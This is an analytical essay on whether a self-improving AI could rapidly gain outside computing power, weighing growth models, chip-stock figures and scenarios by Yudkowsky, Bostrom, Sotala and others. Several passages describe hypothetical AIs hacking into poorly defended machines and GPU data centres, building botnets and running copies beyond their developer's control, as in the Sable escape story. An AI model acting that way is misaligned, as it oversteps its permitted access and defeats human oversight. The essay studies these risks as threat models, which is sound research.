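# Could a Self-Improving AI Quickly Acquire Outside Computing Power?

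## What is the claim that an AI could escape hardware limits by getting more computers?

Since at least 2008, some writers have argued that an early AI would not need anybody to build new computers, because the world is already full of them and the AI could buy, rent, steal or be given as many as it wanted. Many other people who think about how fast machine intelligence could grow expect hardware to slow it, since computers cost money and take time to make. In their view, even an AI that knew how to improve itself would have to wait for chips, buildings and electricity before it could use the improvements. If the first group is right, one of the main reasons to expect machine intelligence to rise gradually no longer holds. Whether they are right depends at least as much on facts about chips, markets and computer security as on facts about AI.

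### Compute, training and takeoff

The claim concerns compute, short for computing power. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, people use the word both for a total number of operations and for a rate, operations per second. Large AI systems get their compute from AI accelerators, chips built for the repetitive arithmetic in AI models. The best-known kind are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Accelerators differ a good deal in speed, so counting chips alone can mislead. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of a single Nvidia H100. For example, *AI scaling*, a running data collection from the research group Epoch AI, puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (another family of accelerators) in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips but 2 million H100-equivalents.

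Developers use compute for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model. Training takes vastly more compute than running one copy. Based on one forecast of both amounts, the essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people Intel or Google employs. The exact figure depends on the forecast's accuracy, but the broader conclusion seems more reliable. A newly trained AI may have a lot of hardware available if its developer lets it use the computers it was trained on.

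Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Because a model is a file, an AI could in principle replicate itself by copying its weights to another machine and running them there. The argument about outside computers depends on this ability.

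In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods that make it capable, then uses the gain to improve them further. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

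Bostrom's model of the process fits on a line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. More hardware can affect both recalcitrance and optimization power. If adding machines is an easy way to make the system smarter, recalcitrance is low, and once the AI does its own research, extra machines also add optimization power.

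### Why hardware might hold a takeoff back

The argument that hardware would slow a self-improving AI starts with the growth in compute behind past AI progress. The compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years over that time, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building bigger clusters. Demand exceeded supply, and even companies with budgets in the billions had to wait months or years for large orders.

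The wait for more computing power depends heavily on the size of the order. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates it at about zero for a developer renting less than $30 million of compute, half a year for one buying up to $1 billion of chips, and one to two years for one that has to build a $3 billion data centre. An AI could therefore get a small amount of compute almost immediately, but a large amount would take years through ordinary purchasing and construction.

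*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a way to write the brake down. Let P be the compute that existing infrastructure can support, counting power, cooling and networks as well as chips, and let R(x) be the compute needed to run a system of capability x. Then a system can run only if

R(x) ≤ P

and the paper approximates the requirement as an exponential,

R(x) = R(h) · e^(κ(x − h))

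where h is human-level capability and κ (kappa) sets how steeply the hardware bill climbs. Better algorithms can lower the bill. But if they do not lower it fast enough, a self-improving AI reaches a point where it can design a successor that no available machine can run.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what an AI would gain from more computers. If an acquisition multiplies P, the compute open to one AI, by a factor k (the hardware multiple), the highest capability that fits rises by (ln k)/κ. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the ceiling by the same amount, and each step takes ten times as many machines as the one before. This is a local approximation, and nobody has measured κ for systems beyond human level, so I would rely on it only for the general shape of the relationship.

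Some researchers doubt that hardware is what limits AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly produce faster and faster advances, even if the stock of hardware stayed fixed from then on. For anyone who accepts this, acquiring outside computers would only speed up an intelligence explosion that would happen anyway. The claim about acquiring computers matters mainly to people who think software gains would soon stall without more machines to test and run them on.

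### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of a catastrophe from AI, set out the claim in 2008, during a long public argument with the economist Robin Hanson over how plausible a very fast takeoff was. He imagined a fairly capable general AI running on a cluster of a thousand ordinary processors (CPUs). The AI is still improving itself, but so slowly that it has effectively stalled. It calculates that just the changes it already has in mind will take another fifty years.

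In this scenario, the AI takes over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet. Yudkowsky thought this might not require what people would call genius. He argued that humans are bad at reading machine code because they have no sense organ for it, and that an AI might get far by applying fairly low-grade reasoning to a great deal of code. In a lawful version, the AI finds a service with practically unlimited demand, rents an enormous amount of compute, and needs only half of it to earn the rent.

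Yudkowsky called this kind of event a resource bonanza. Taking the machines is not itself self-improvement, and it doesn't immediately make the AI cleverer, because the AI is running the same algorithms on more hardware. But each later improvement also runs on the added machines and so yields more, which Yudkowsky compared to piling up uranium until it goes critical.

If the AI gets 5,000 times its original hardware and its work speeds up in proportion, the fifty years shrink to less than four days. Yudkowsky also considered a much lower rate of return, at which a 10,000-fold gain in compute produces only a tenfold speed-up and the same changes take five years. Compounding, which this figure leaves out, could shorten the five years considerably. Still, the difference between the two rates moves the scenario from Bostrom's fast band to the moderate one, even if the AI is just as successful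 at getting computers.

The figure of 5,000 comes from a comparison in Yudkowsky's essay. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. That is a little over two doublings for evolution and about twelve for the AI. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that human experience offers no guide to a mind that can change the size of its own brain at will. The comparison has no support as a forecast, because Yudkowsky gave no calculation for the five minutes and said the subject as a whole had too many jumps and bottlenecks for quantitative prediction.

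Yudkowsky's claim applies only to an AI that is already improving itself, even if slowly, because a stupid program would remain stupid on a computer the size of the Moon. An AI that gained a million machines could run a million copies of itself or, if its design allowed, one much larger system. He expected far more from the larger system, because four chimpanzees do not add up to one human.

### Bostrom's version

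*Superintelligence* treats the matter more as economics. *Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom as holding that hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. In the longer run, chips improve anyway. Success would also cause a spike in demand and raise prices, which Bostrom expected to make the world's installed capacity grow quickly. A project that bought during the spike would pay the higher prices immediately but benefit from the new factories only later.

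How easily a project could expand depends on how much hardware it already uses. If its program fits on one desktop computer, a thousandfold expansion takes a thousand desktops, which a small firm could pay for. If the program already fills a supercomputer, the same expansion takes a thousand supercomputers. A participant in the discussion under the guide conceded that a human-level AI using very little hardware could cheaply buy much more, but wondered why its makers would not have done so already.

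Bostrom had earlier been more doubtful about what extra money could do. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he gave the example of a $94 million machine that the US government had ordered for nuclear weapons work, which would perform three trillion operations per second. He concluded that even massive extra funding would add very little computing power in the short term. I don't think the two passages really conflict. The early one is about the fastest single machine in the world, which no amount of money could have made much faster that year. Buying thousands of ordinary machines avoids that limit, provided the AI can do its work on them.

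### Other statements of the claim

Between Yudkowsky's essay and Bostrom's book, Sotala (2010) briefly made the same suggestion in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*. An AI might buy a lot of hardware, or get processing power illegally through a botnet, a network of machines that somebody controls without their owners' consent. In Sotala's scenario, the AI would use the hardware to run copies of itself, which would work together like a perfectly coordinated society.

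Sotala's paper gives useful figures. Estimates of botnet size at the time ranged from a few thousand machines to 350,000. A top personal computer could reach 10^11 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), so a botnet of 350,000 such machines would have reached 3.5 × 10^16 FLOPS. Real networks were slower. Folding@home, which runs scientific calculations on volunteers' computers, had 290,000 active clients and reached around 10^15 FLOPS, or about a thirtieth of a top machine's speed per client.

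How much that computing power would help an AI depends on how much hardware the AI needs to think. Sotala cited an estimate of 10^11 operations per second for the human brain, by which one good desktop already matched a person and the big botnet matched the population of a city. But Sotala also cited 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS for software that copies a brain in biological detail. Even at the low end of that range, the whole idealised botnet would supply only 3.5 per cent of the computing power needed for one brain.

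Writers who expected an AI to need little computing power described what is more commonly called a hardware overhang, meaning existing compute that an AI could use but does not yet use. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls it a "computing overhang" and says it arises when processors keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remain undiscovered. Once somebody finds the algorithms, AIs could copy themselves across a huge amount of cheap compute until they outnumbered people. Yudkowsky also used "overhang" for the gap in raw speed between processors that perform two billion steps a second and neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. An AI would exploit that gap on the machines it already had.

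More recent versions of the claim start from systems like today's. *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives four vignettes* includes a story about a model that a user leaves running for several weeks to gather information. To gather it faster, the model starts breaking into machines with GPUs. The largest data centres are too well secured, but it gets enough hardware from smaller ones, or from botnets, to run thousands of copies of itself. This is a serious incident, but it involves far less computing power than the whole Internet.

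Yudkowsky returned to the theme with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose central story is about a fictional AI named Sable that escapes its developer's control. AI in Context made a video based on the story, and its notes, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote the book's passages on hardware. Sable starts on 200,000 GPUs and gets through more than a trillion units of thought in sixteen hours. If each unit were worth one English word, the same amount of thinking would take a person fourteen thousand years. Sable also follows a "parallel scaling law", so it performs better the more machines it runs on, as a single mind with shared memories. The video makers dropped this feature and had Sable run as many separate copies because they wanted an AI closer to current ones.

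A 5,000-fold increase in hardware requires far more computers now than it did in 2008, because the starting point is larger. Starting from a thousand CPUs, it required five million, which the Internet could supply even then. For Sable, the same increase would require a billion GPUs, which is far out of reach judging by a rough comparison with Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in a quarter.

### Ways of getting computers, and what one haul is worth

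In all these stories, an AI gets more computers by one or more of four routes. The AI, or a person or company acting for it, can buy machines, which need delivery, space and power. It can rent them from a cloud provider, whose machines are already running, though the provider may carry out know-your-customer checks to verify the buyer's identity. It can hack into them, which takes no money but works only until the owners notice and act. Or people can give it the machines. This last route gets the least attention in the fiction and may be the most natural, since Bostrom expected an AI's new abilities to attract interest and investment. A developer that moves a promising model onto a bigger cluster gives it more compute, even if the model did not plan for this.

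A single haul of computers, by any route, increases an AI's computing power only once. One critic in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected to the overhang argument because an AI can use up an overhang only once. By Epoch AI's count, the compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For a project whose hardware grew at that rate, a sudden tenfold gain would equal two and a half years of growth, and a 5,000-fold gain would equal a little over nine years.

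Acquiring computers can produce continuing growth if the AI reinvests what it gains. Yudkowsky compared this to a bond, where an investor's total returns grow exponentially if the interest is reinvested but only linearly if it is spent. An AI that rents machines, earns more than the rent and uses the surplus to rent more is reinvesting, at least until it runs out of customers or machines to rent. A botnet does not grow this way unless the AI uses it to earn money or break into more machines. A one-off jump in computing power can also start continuing growth if it carries the AI past the crossover and the AI's own research then keeps the process going. Most of the alarming versions of the claim assume that this would happen.

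### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its stories, the argument needs all of the following.

1. **The AI is short of compute.** It could put more to good use, and the shortage holds it back more than missing ideas or slow experiments do.
2. **Much more compute exists.** The hardware multiple on offer is large, after setting aside machines too weak or too specialised to help.
3. **The AI can get it quickly.** That means in minutes, days or weeks, before anyone stops it, and well ahead of the years that new construction takes.
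4. **The AI can use what it gets.** If the machines are of mixed types, scattered over the world and joined only by ordinary Internet connections, they must still be able to do the work.
5. **Using it speeds up self-improvement greatly.** Extra hardware has to turn into faster research, and a tenfold speed-up on a fifty-year job may not be enough.

These have to hold for the same AI at the same time, and they partly conflict. A program small enough to run on a desktop could expand onto vastly more hardware, but it may be too weak to earn money or break into anything. An AI like Sable has the skill, but it already has 200,000 GPUs and would need the equivalent of 200,000 more just to double its compute. The claim is most convincing for an AI that is capable enough to acquire computers but still runs on few of them. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an AI is ever likely to exist.

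If no large stock of usable machines exists, the whole claim fails. If the AI can get such machines but self-improvement barely speeds up, there is no fast takeoff, though a great many copies of the AI may still run on computers that its developer does not control.

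## How much would more hardware speed up an AI's self-improvement?

The argument's last premise is that extra hardware greatly speeds up self-improvement. Yudkowsky's lower guess is that 10,000 times the compute would cut the AI's work from fifty years to five. If speed rises as a fixed power of compute, that power is 0.25, because 10,000^0.25 = 10. With 5,000 times the compute, the AI would then work about 8.4 times as fast and need about six years.

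With an exponent that low, adding hardware would not speed up the work much. Ten times the compute would still leave 28 years of work. To finish in one year, the AI would need 50^4 (6.25 million) times its original compute, and to finish in a month it would need about 130 billion times. If speed rose in proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), 600 times the compute would be enough to finish in a month.

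Yudkowsky based his guess partly on chess. A program that searches through possible moves usually needs exponentially more computing to climb the rankings at a steady pace, while human players seem to climb steadily with steady study. He thought this was because the program Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves, whereas Garry Kasparov, the champion who played it, searched among regularities he had learned. Yudkowsky placed his imagined AI somewhere between the two, but nobody had built such a machine, so he relied on intuition, and a different intuition would give a different exponent.

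### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard way of describing research that feeds on its own results, and several researchers have adapted it to AI. The version here is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful thinking an AI gets out of each unit of hardware, and let H be its hardware. The total research effort is then S·H, and the percentage growth rate of S is

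growth rate of S = c · (S·H)^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives an equivalent equation from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, on the assumption that AI does all the research. Yudkowsky's guess amounts to λ = 0.25.

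Multiplying H once by k raises the growth rate by a factor of k^λ. Whether the growth rate then rises or falls depends on the exponent of S in the equation, which is λ − β. Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The size of k doesn't affect which of these happens.

What the haul does is run the same history at a higher speed. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the first doubling of software efficiency would take ten years. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, so the doublings take 10, 11.9 and 14.1 years, and so on. With 10,000 times the hardware they take 1, 1.2 and 1.4 years, which is much faster but still slowing. If β is only 0.1, each doubling takes about 10 per cent less time than the last, and the equation sends S to infinity after about 101 years. The extra hardware brings that date forward to about ten years.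 (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Some limit would stop the process first.)

In Yudkowsky's figures, if the AI's fifty-year estimate ignored compounding (the help that each change gives to the next), then fifty years and five years are both too long by the same proportion.

A process that fizzles can still make software much more efficient. In the example with β at 0.5, the AI with the extra hardware takes about 48 years to slow down to its old rate of progress. By then its software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start.

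### The uranium comparison

Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile implies that acquiring many more computers could do more than this. Each fission in the pile releases neutrons that may cause further fissions or escape. In a bigger pile, a smaller share of them escapes, so each fission causes more fissions on average. Once that average passes one, a reaction that would have died out grows instead.

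In the growth model, more hardware shortens the time between one improvement and the next, but each improvement does no more than before to offset the growing difficulty of finding another. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Shortening it speeds up a reaction's growth or decline but doesn't change which of the two happens. So if the model is right, Yudkowsky's comparison fails, and a one-time gain in hardware cannot turn self-improvement that would die out into an explosion.

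The model's result depends on λ and β being constant at every scale, and they may not be. The clearest exception would be a minimum scale below which an AI has no skill at AI research. Yudkowsky expected progress to jump when an AI first understands AI theory well enough to do original work in it. If a system with that skill needs fifty times the compute the AI has, a fiftyfold increase would change what kind of research the AI can do as well as its speed, and the uranium comparison holds. His own scenario doesn't quite fit this, since the AI in it already improves itself slowly and so must have some of the skill before it takes over any computers.

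A weaker version of the same effect has better support. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses methods that do little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. He gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. An AI that suddenly got far more compute could retry ideas that had failed on its old machines and find that some now work. New improvements would be easier to find until the AI had used up the ones that its new scale made available.

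Additional compute could also help more than its size suggests if the AI's overhead is fixed. Suppose an AI uses 99 per cent of its compute to keep itself running, for example by earning money for rent, and has 1 per cent left for research. If it doubles its compute and the overhead stays the same, its research compute rises 101-fold. That would be a dramatic increase for a small operation, but λ and β would stay the same.

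### When the hardware keeps growing

A haul matters more if it is the start of a habit. Suppose that hardware grows with ability, as S^θ. With θ (theta) at zero, hardware is fixed, and with θ at 1, every doubling of software efficiency brings a doubling of hardware. Put into the growth equation, this changes the condition for acceleration to

λ(1 + θ) > β

With λ at 0.25 and β at 0.5, the AI needs θ above 1, so its hardware must grow faster than its software improves. With β at 0.3, θ only has to exceed 0.2. An AI that can repeatedly turn better software into modestly more machines could therefore cross the threshold, which no single theft of hardware would let it do.

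Ord describes a 1985 model of this kind by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making chips faster, so that each doubling of chip speed also doubled the speed at which the AIs worked. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and chip speed would become infinite after four years. Ord points out that making chips faster has required more and more labour and capital, and that there is a limit to how quickly a factory can produce a new generation.

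Buying existing chips avoids the need to build a factory, as long as there are chips to buy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this route in a larger model that adds up the strength of three feedback channels: AI improves algorithms directly, the money AI earns pays for more training compute and data, and that money also pays for the compute that research uses. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds one, so channels that are each too weak alone can be enough together. The economists consider it obvious that AI companies already turn better models into revenue and revenue into chips, but they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the software loop.

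*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth goes to infinity within six years. That would be extraordinary by any ordinary economic standard, but much slower than a fast takeoff, which would take minutes or days.

Ben Hoffman asked how an AI should divide its effort between the two inputs. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, he assumes that intelligence rises with S^a · H^b, where a and b are the weights of software and hardware. The AI can work on its own algorithms or earn money and buy hardware, and it makes progress on each in proportion to the effort it puts in. To grow as fast as possible, it should give software a share of

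a / (a + b)

of its effort and spend the rest earning money. If the weights are equal, the AI divides its time in half.

The price of hardware does not affect this share. When machines are cheap, the AI ends up owning more of them, but each further machine adds proportionally less to what it has, and the two effects cancel. Hoffman finds that the share also stays the same if hardware prices fall steadily or if the AI's wages rise steadily. How fast the AI grows depends on a + b. Growth is exponential if the sum is 1 and slower if it is less than 1. If the sum is greater than 1, intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

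Hoffman wanted to know whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. An AI that mostly improves its own software can do so in private, with few outside inputs. If hardware matters more, the AI spends most of its effort trading, and its growth depends on paying customers and chip suppliers, which makes a sudden private takeoff less likely.

His formula assumes that the AI has built up software and hardware in the best proportion, which suddenly acquiring a lot of hardware would upset. By the same reasoning, an AI with far more hardware than its software justifies should stop earning money and work only on software until the balance returns. With equal weights, this doubles the effort going into software, on top of whatever the extra hardware contributes. The model also assumes that the AI can buy any amount of hardware at the going price, so it doesn't cover what happens when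 sellers run out.

### Evidence on software returns

This is of little use without values for λ and β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the ratio λ/β in Forethought's report on software feedback. They call it r and define it as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In the growth model, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

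An imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month illustrates the effect of more hardware. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AIs. If the number of papers needed triples each time, to six and then eighteen, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the number rises by only half each time, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the whole series of doublings finishes in eight months. Starting with twice the hardware would halve all of these times, but in the first case each doubling would still take longer than the last.

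For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimate that r is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic problem. These figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between about 1 and 4.

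They then lower the estimate again, to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware grew throughout the period the data cover. Researchers kept getting bigger machines for their experiments, and they could try methods that were untested at each new scale. With a fixed stock of hardware, both advantages disappear. This adjustment is probably the best reason in the report to think that outside computers would matter, since it moves the estimate from a range where acceleration is likely to one where it may or may not happen. But the adjustment is a judgement, and it reflects the benefit of hardware that grows year after year, whereas a single haul of outside computers would supply that benefit only once.

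Davidson has since argued that part of the adjustment should be small. If a company compares this year's algorithms with last year's, training compute grows only a limited amount between the two measurements, so methods that work best at large scale inflate the result only a little. He is guessing at how companies take these measurements, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

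Software could improve quickly even if each doubling of its capability took longer than the last. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about thirty times as capable in a little under a year. With more hardware, an AI that started more slowly could reach the same pace, even if its progress never accelerated on its own.

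Cunningham and colleagues use current data, measuring AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025 to put results from many AI tests on one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents became available. They say this figure has been rising lately and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

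### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers who study these feedback loops disagree most about experiments. AI can supply an AI company with ideas and code, but testing which ideas work takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on experimental compute and on data among the factors that may slow software progress even after AI takes over the research.

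Eth and Davidson think an AI could work around a shortage of computing power. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Millions of AIs doing research could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. These methods seem plausible, but nobody has shown that they would keep working through many successive doublings.

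Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how far AI companies substitute researchers for experimental compute when the relative prices of the two change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they later wrote with colleagues, describes those findings as inconclusive.

In November 2026, METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, released new evidence based on unusual access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that METR attributes most of the continuing speed-up to AI. The evidence for that attribution is hard to judge from outside because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment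 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra's calculation shows why experiments matter so much. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so for overall progress to double, they had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute are about equally important to finding better algorithms, labour had to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She puts the required speed-up at about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

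In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli gives more of the credit to hardware. He argues that a company whose researchers had become so much more productive would have had a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Tadepalli infers this increase from the incentive, so his result depends on whether Anthropic actually made it. His calculation uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which

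software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This formula gives alternatives to Yudkowsky's exponent. If an AI used all its new machines for experiments, its progress would rise as the 0.45 power of its compute. If it also ran proportionally more copies of itself as researchers, and the copies were as useful as faster researchers, the two exponents would add to 1. The copies would probably be less useful than that, which would put the exponent between 0.45 and 1. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up in labour means every researcher working ten times as fast, and that a team of ten people does not get ten times as much done as one person.

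| Compute multiplied by | Fifty years of work at exponent 0.25 | At exponent 0.45 | At exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 years | 18 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 16 years | 6 years | 6 months |
| 5,000 | 6 years | 13 months | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 5 years | 9 months | 2 days |

The bottom rows assume hauls that may not be available. In the top row, even proportional returns leave five years of work.

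If an AI's progress were severely limited by how many experiments it could run, an intelligence explosion would be less likely, but extra hardware would be more valuable because no amount of thinking could replace it. The case for getting more computers is therefore strongest if experiments are a constraint and the AI is otherwise good enough to use the extra computers.

Training time is another constraint. Training a leading model can take months, and an AI that has to train each successor from scratch must wait every time. More machines or better algorithms can shorten the wait. In Eth and Davidson's example, a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency could allow a model ten times as large to be trained in a third of the time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could fall to zero. With a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than any exponential, but it could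 not become infinite on a particular date, as it does in the simplest equations.

### How much hardware is a better algorithm worth?

Another way to value the acquired hardware is to ask how long an AI company would take to get the same benefit from better algorithms. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect.

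Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level in the main phase of training falls to a third each year. For the whole development process, Ho estimated in 2026 that it falls to a tenth each year. At these rates, a tenfold increase in hardware is equivalent to between one and about two years of algorithmic progress, and a 5,000-fold increase is equivalent to between about four and eight years. More hardware therefore saves an AI less time when algorithms are improving faster.

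Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 make the higher rate look more credible. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He thinks progress may keep accelerating as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow, but he still considers compute an important basis for AI research, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

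If algorithms produce most of the gains, an AI has less reason to seek more computers. But if a leading model takes less compute to train than outsiders had thought, an AI would also need fewer computers to train one elsewhere. The 10^26 figure covers only the training of a finished model. It excludes Anthropic's experiments that led to the better algorithms, which could have used several times more compute if Anthropic divided its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024.

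### The case for steep diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on insufficiently supported assumptions about growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and a single bottleneck can slow a process even if everything else speeds up. He also points out that enormous growth in computing power has tended to bring roughly linear improvement on tasks such as chess, the pattern Yudkowsky attributed to unsophisticated programs.

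Economic history gives Thorstad some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software have found much the same when people do the research.

The usual reply accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that what matters is whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Human research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, but once AI does the research, better software also increases the effort, which is why S appears twice in the growth equation. Eth and Davidson also doubt that the first AI able to automate its own development would be near any natural limit. They expect its training to use orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain has performed by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

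Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with other primates. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He argued that such small increases could not have made so much difference if intelligence rose only with the logarithm of computing power. He admitted that the comparison was risky, because evolution might have reorganised the brain without making it much more powerful. He also thought that better "software" had almost certainly mattered more than size, which makes the example weak evidence about what hardware alone would do.

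Neither side has direct evidence about systems beyond human level, but in the growth model the effect of extra hardware depends heavily on β. If λ is 0.25 and β is larger, multiplying the AI's hardware by k eventually makes its software k^(λ/(β − λ)) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been at the same date. For a 10,000-fold increase in hardware, the software becomes 10,000 times as efficient if β is 0.5, about 22 times if β is 1, and less than four times if β is 2.

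## How much more computing power is there to get?

An AI can multiply its hardware 10,000-fold only if it starts with no more than a ten-thousandth of the world's computers. In general, the hardware multiple k has an upper limit:

k ≤ world stock of usable compute / compute the AI already has

To reach this limit, an AI would need every suitable machine on Earth, so any real acquisition would fall well short of it. The limit still shows which AIs could gain enormously from outside computers and which could not, however good they were at acquiring them.

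### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install them, so only about 12 to 16 million were running by then. The stock had tripled in a year.

Epoch AI publishes growth rates for both total AI computing capacity and the capacity added each quarter. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) counts only the chips sold in each quarter and finds growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If quarterly sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will gradually slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

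These figures give a rough total for the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, buyers added about 13 million that year. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, the total will reach about 53 million. Two other estimates are similar. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large sites with a combined 12 million or so H100-equivalents, roughly 27 per cent of the compute in use. That implies a world total of 44 million in July 2026, which is probably an overestimate because the count includes sites still under construction. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027, which implies about 44 million at the end of 2026.

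Fifty million is therefore a fair round figure for late 2026. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a range of about a factor of two, but an error of that size would not change much, because at recent rates the stock doubles every seven months.

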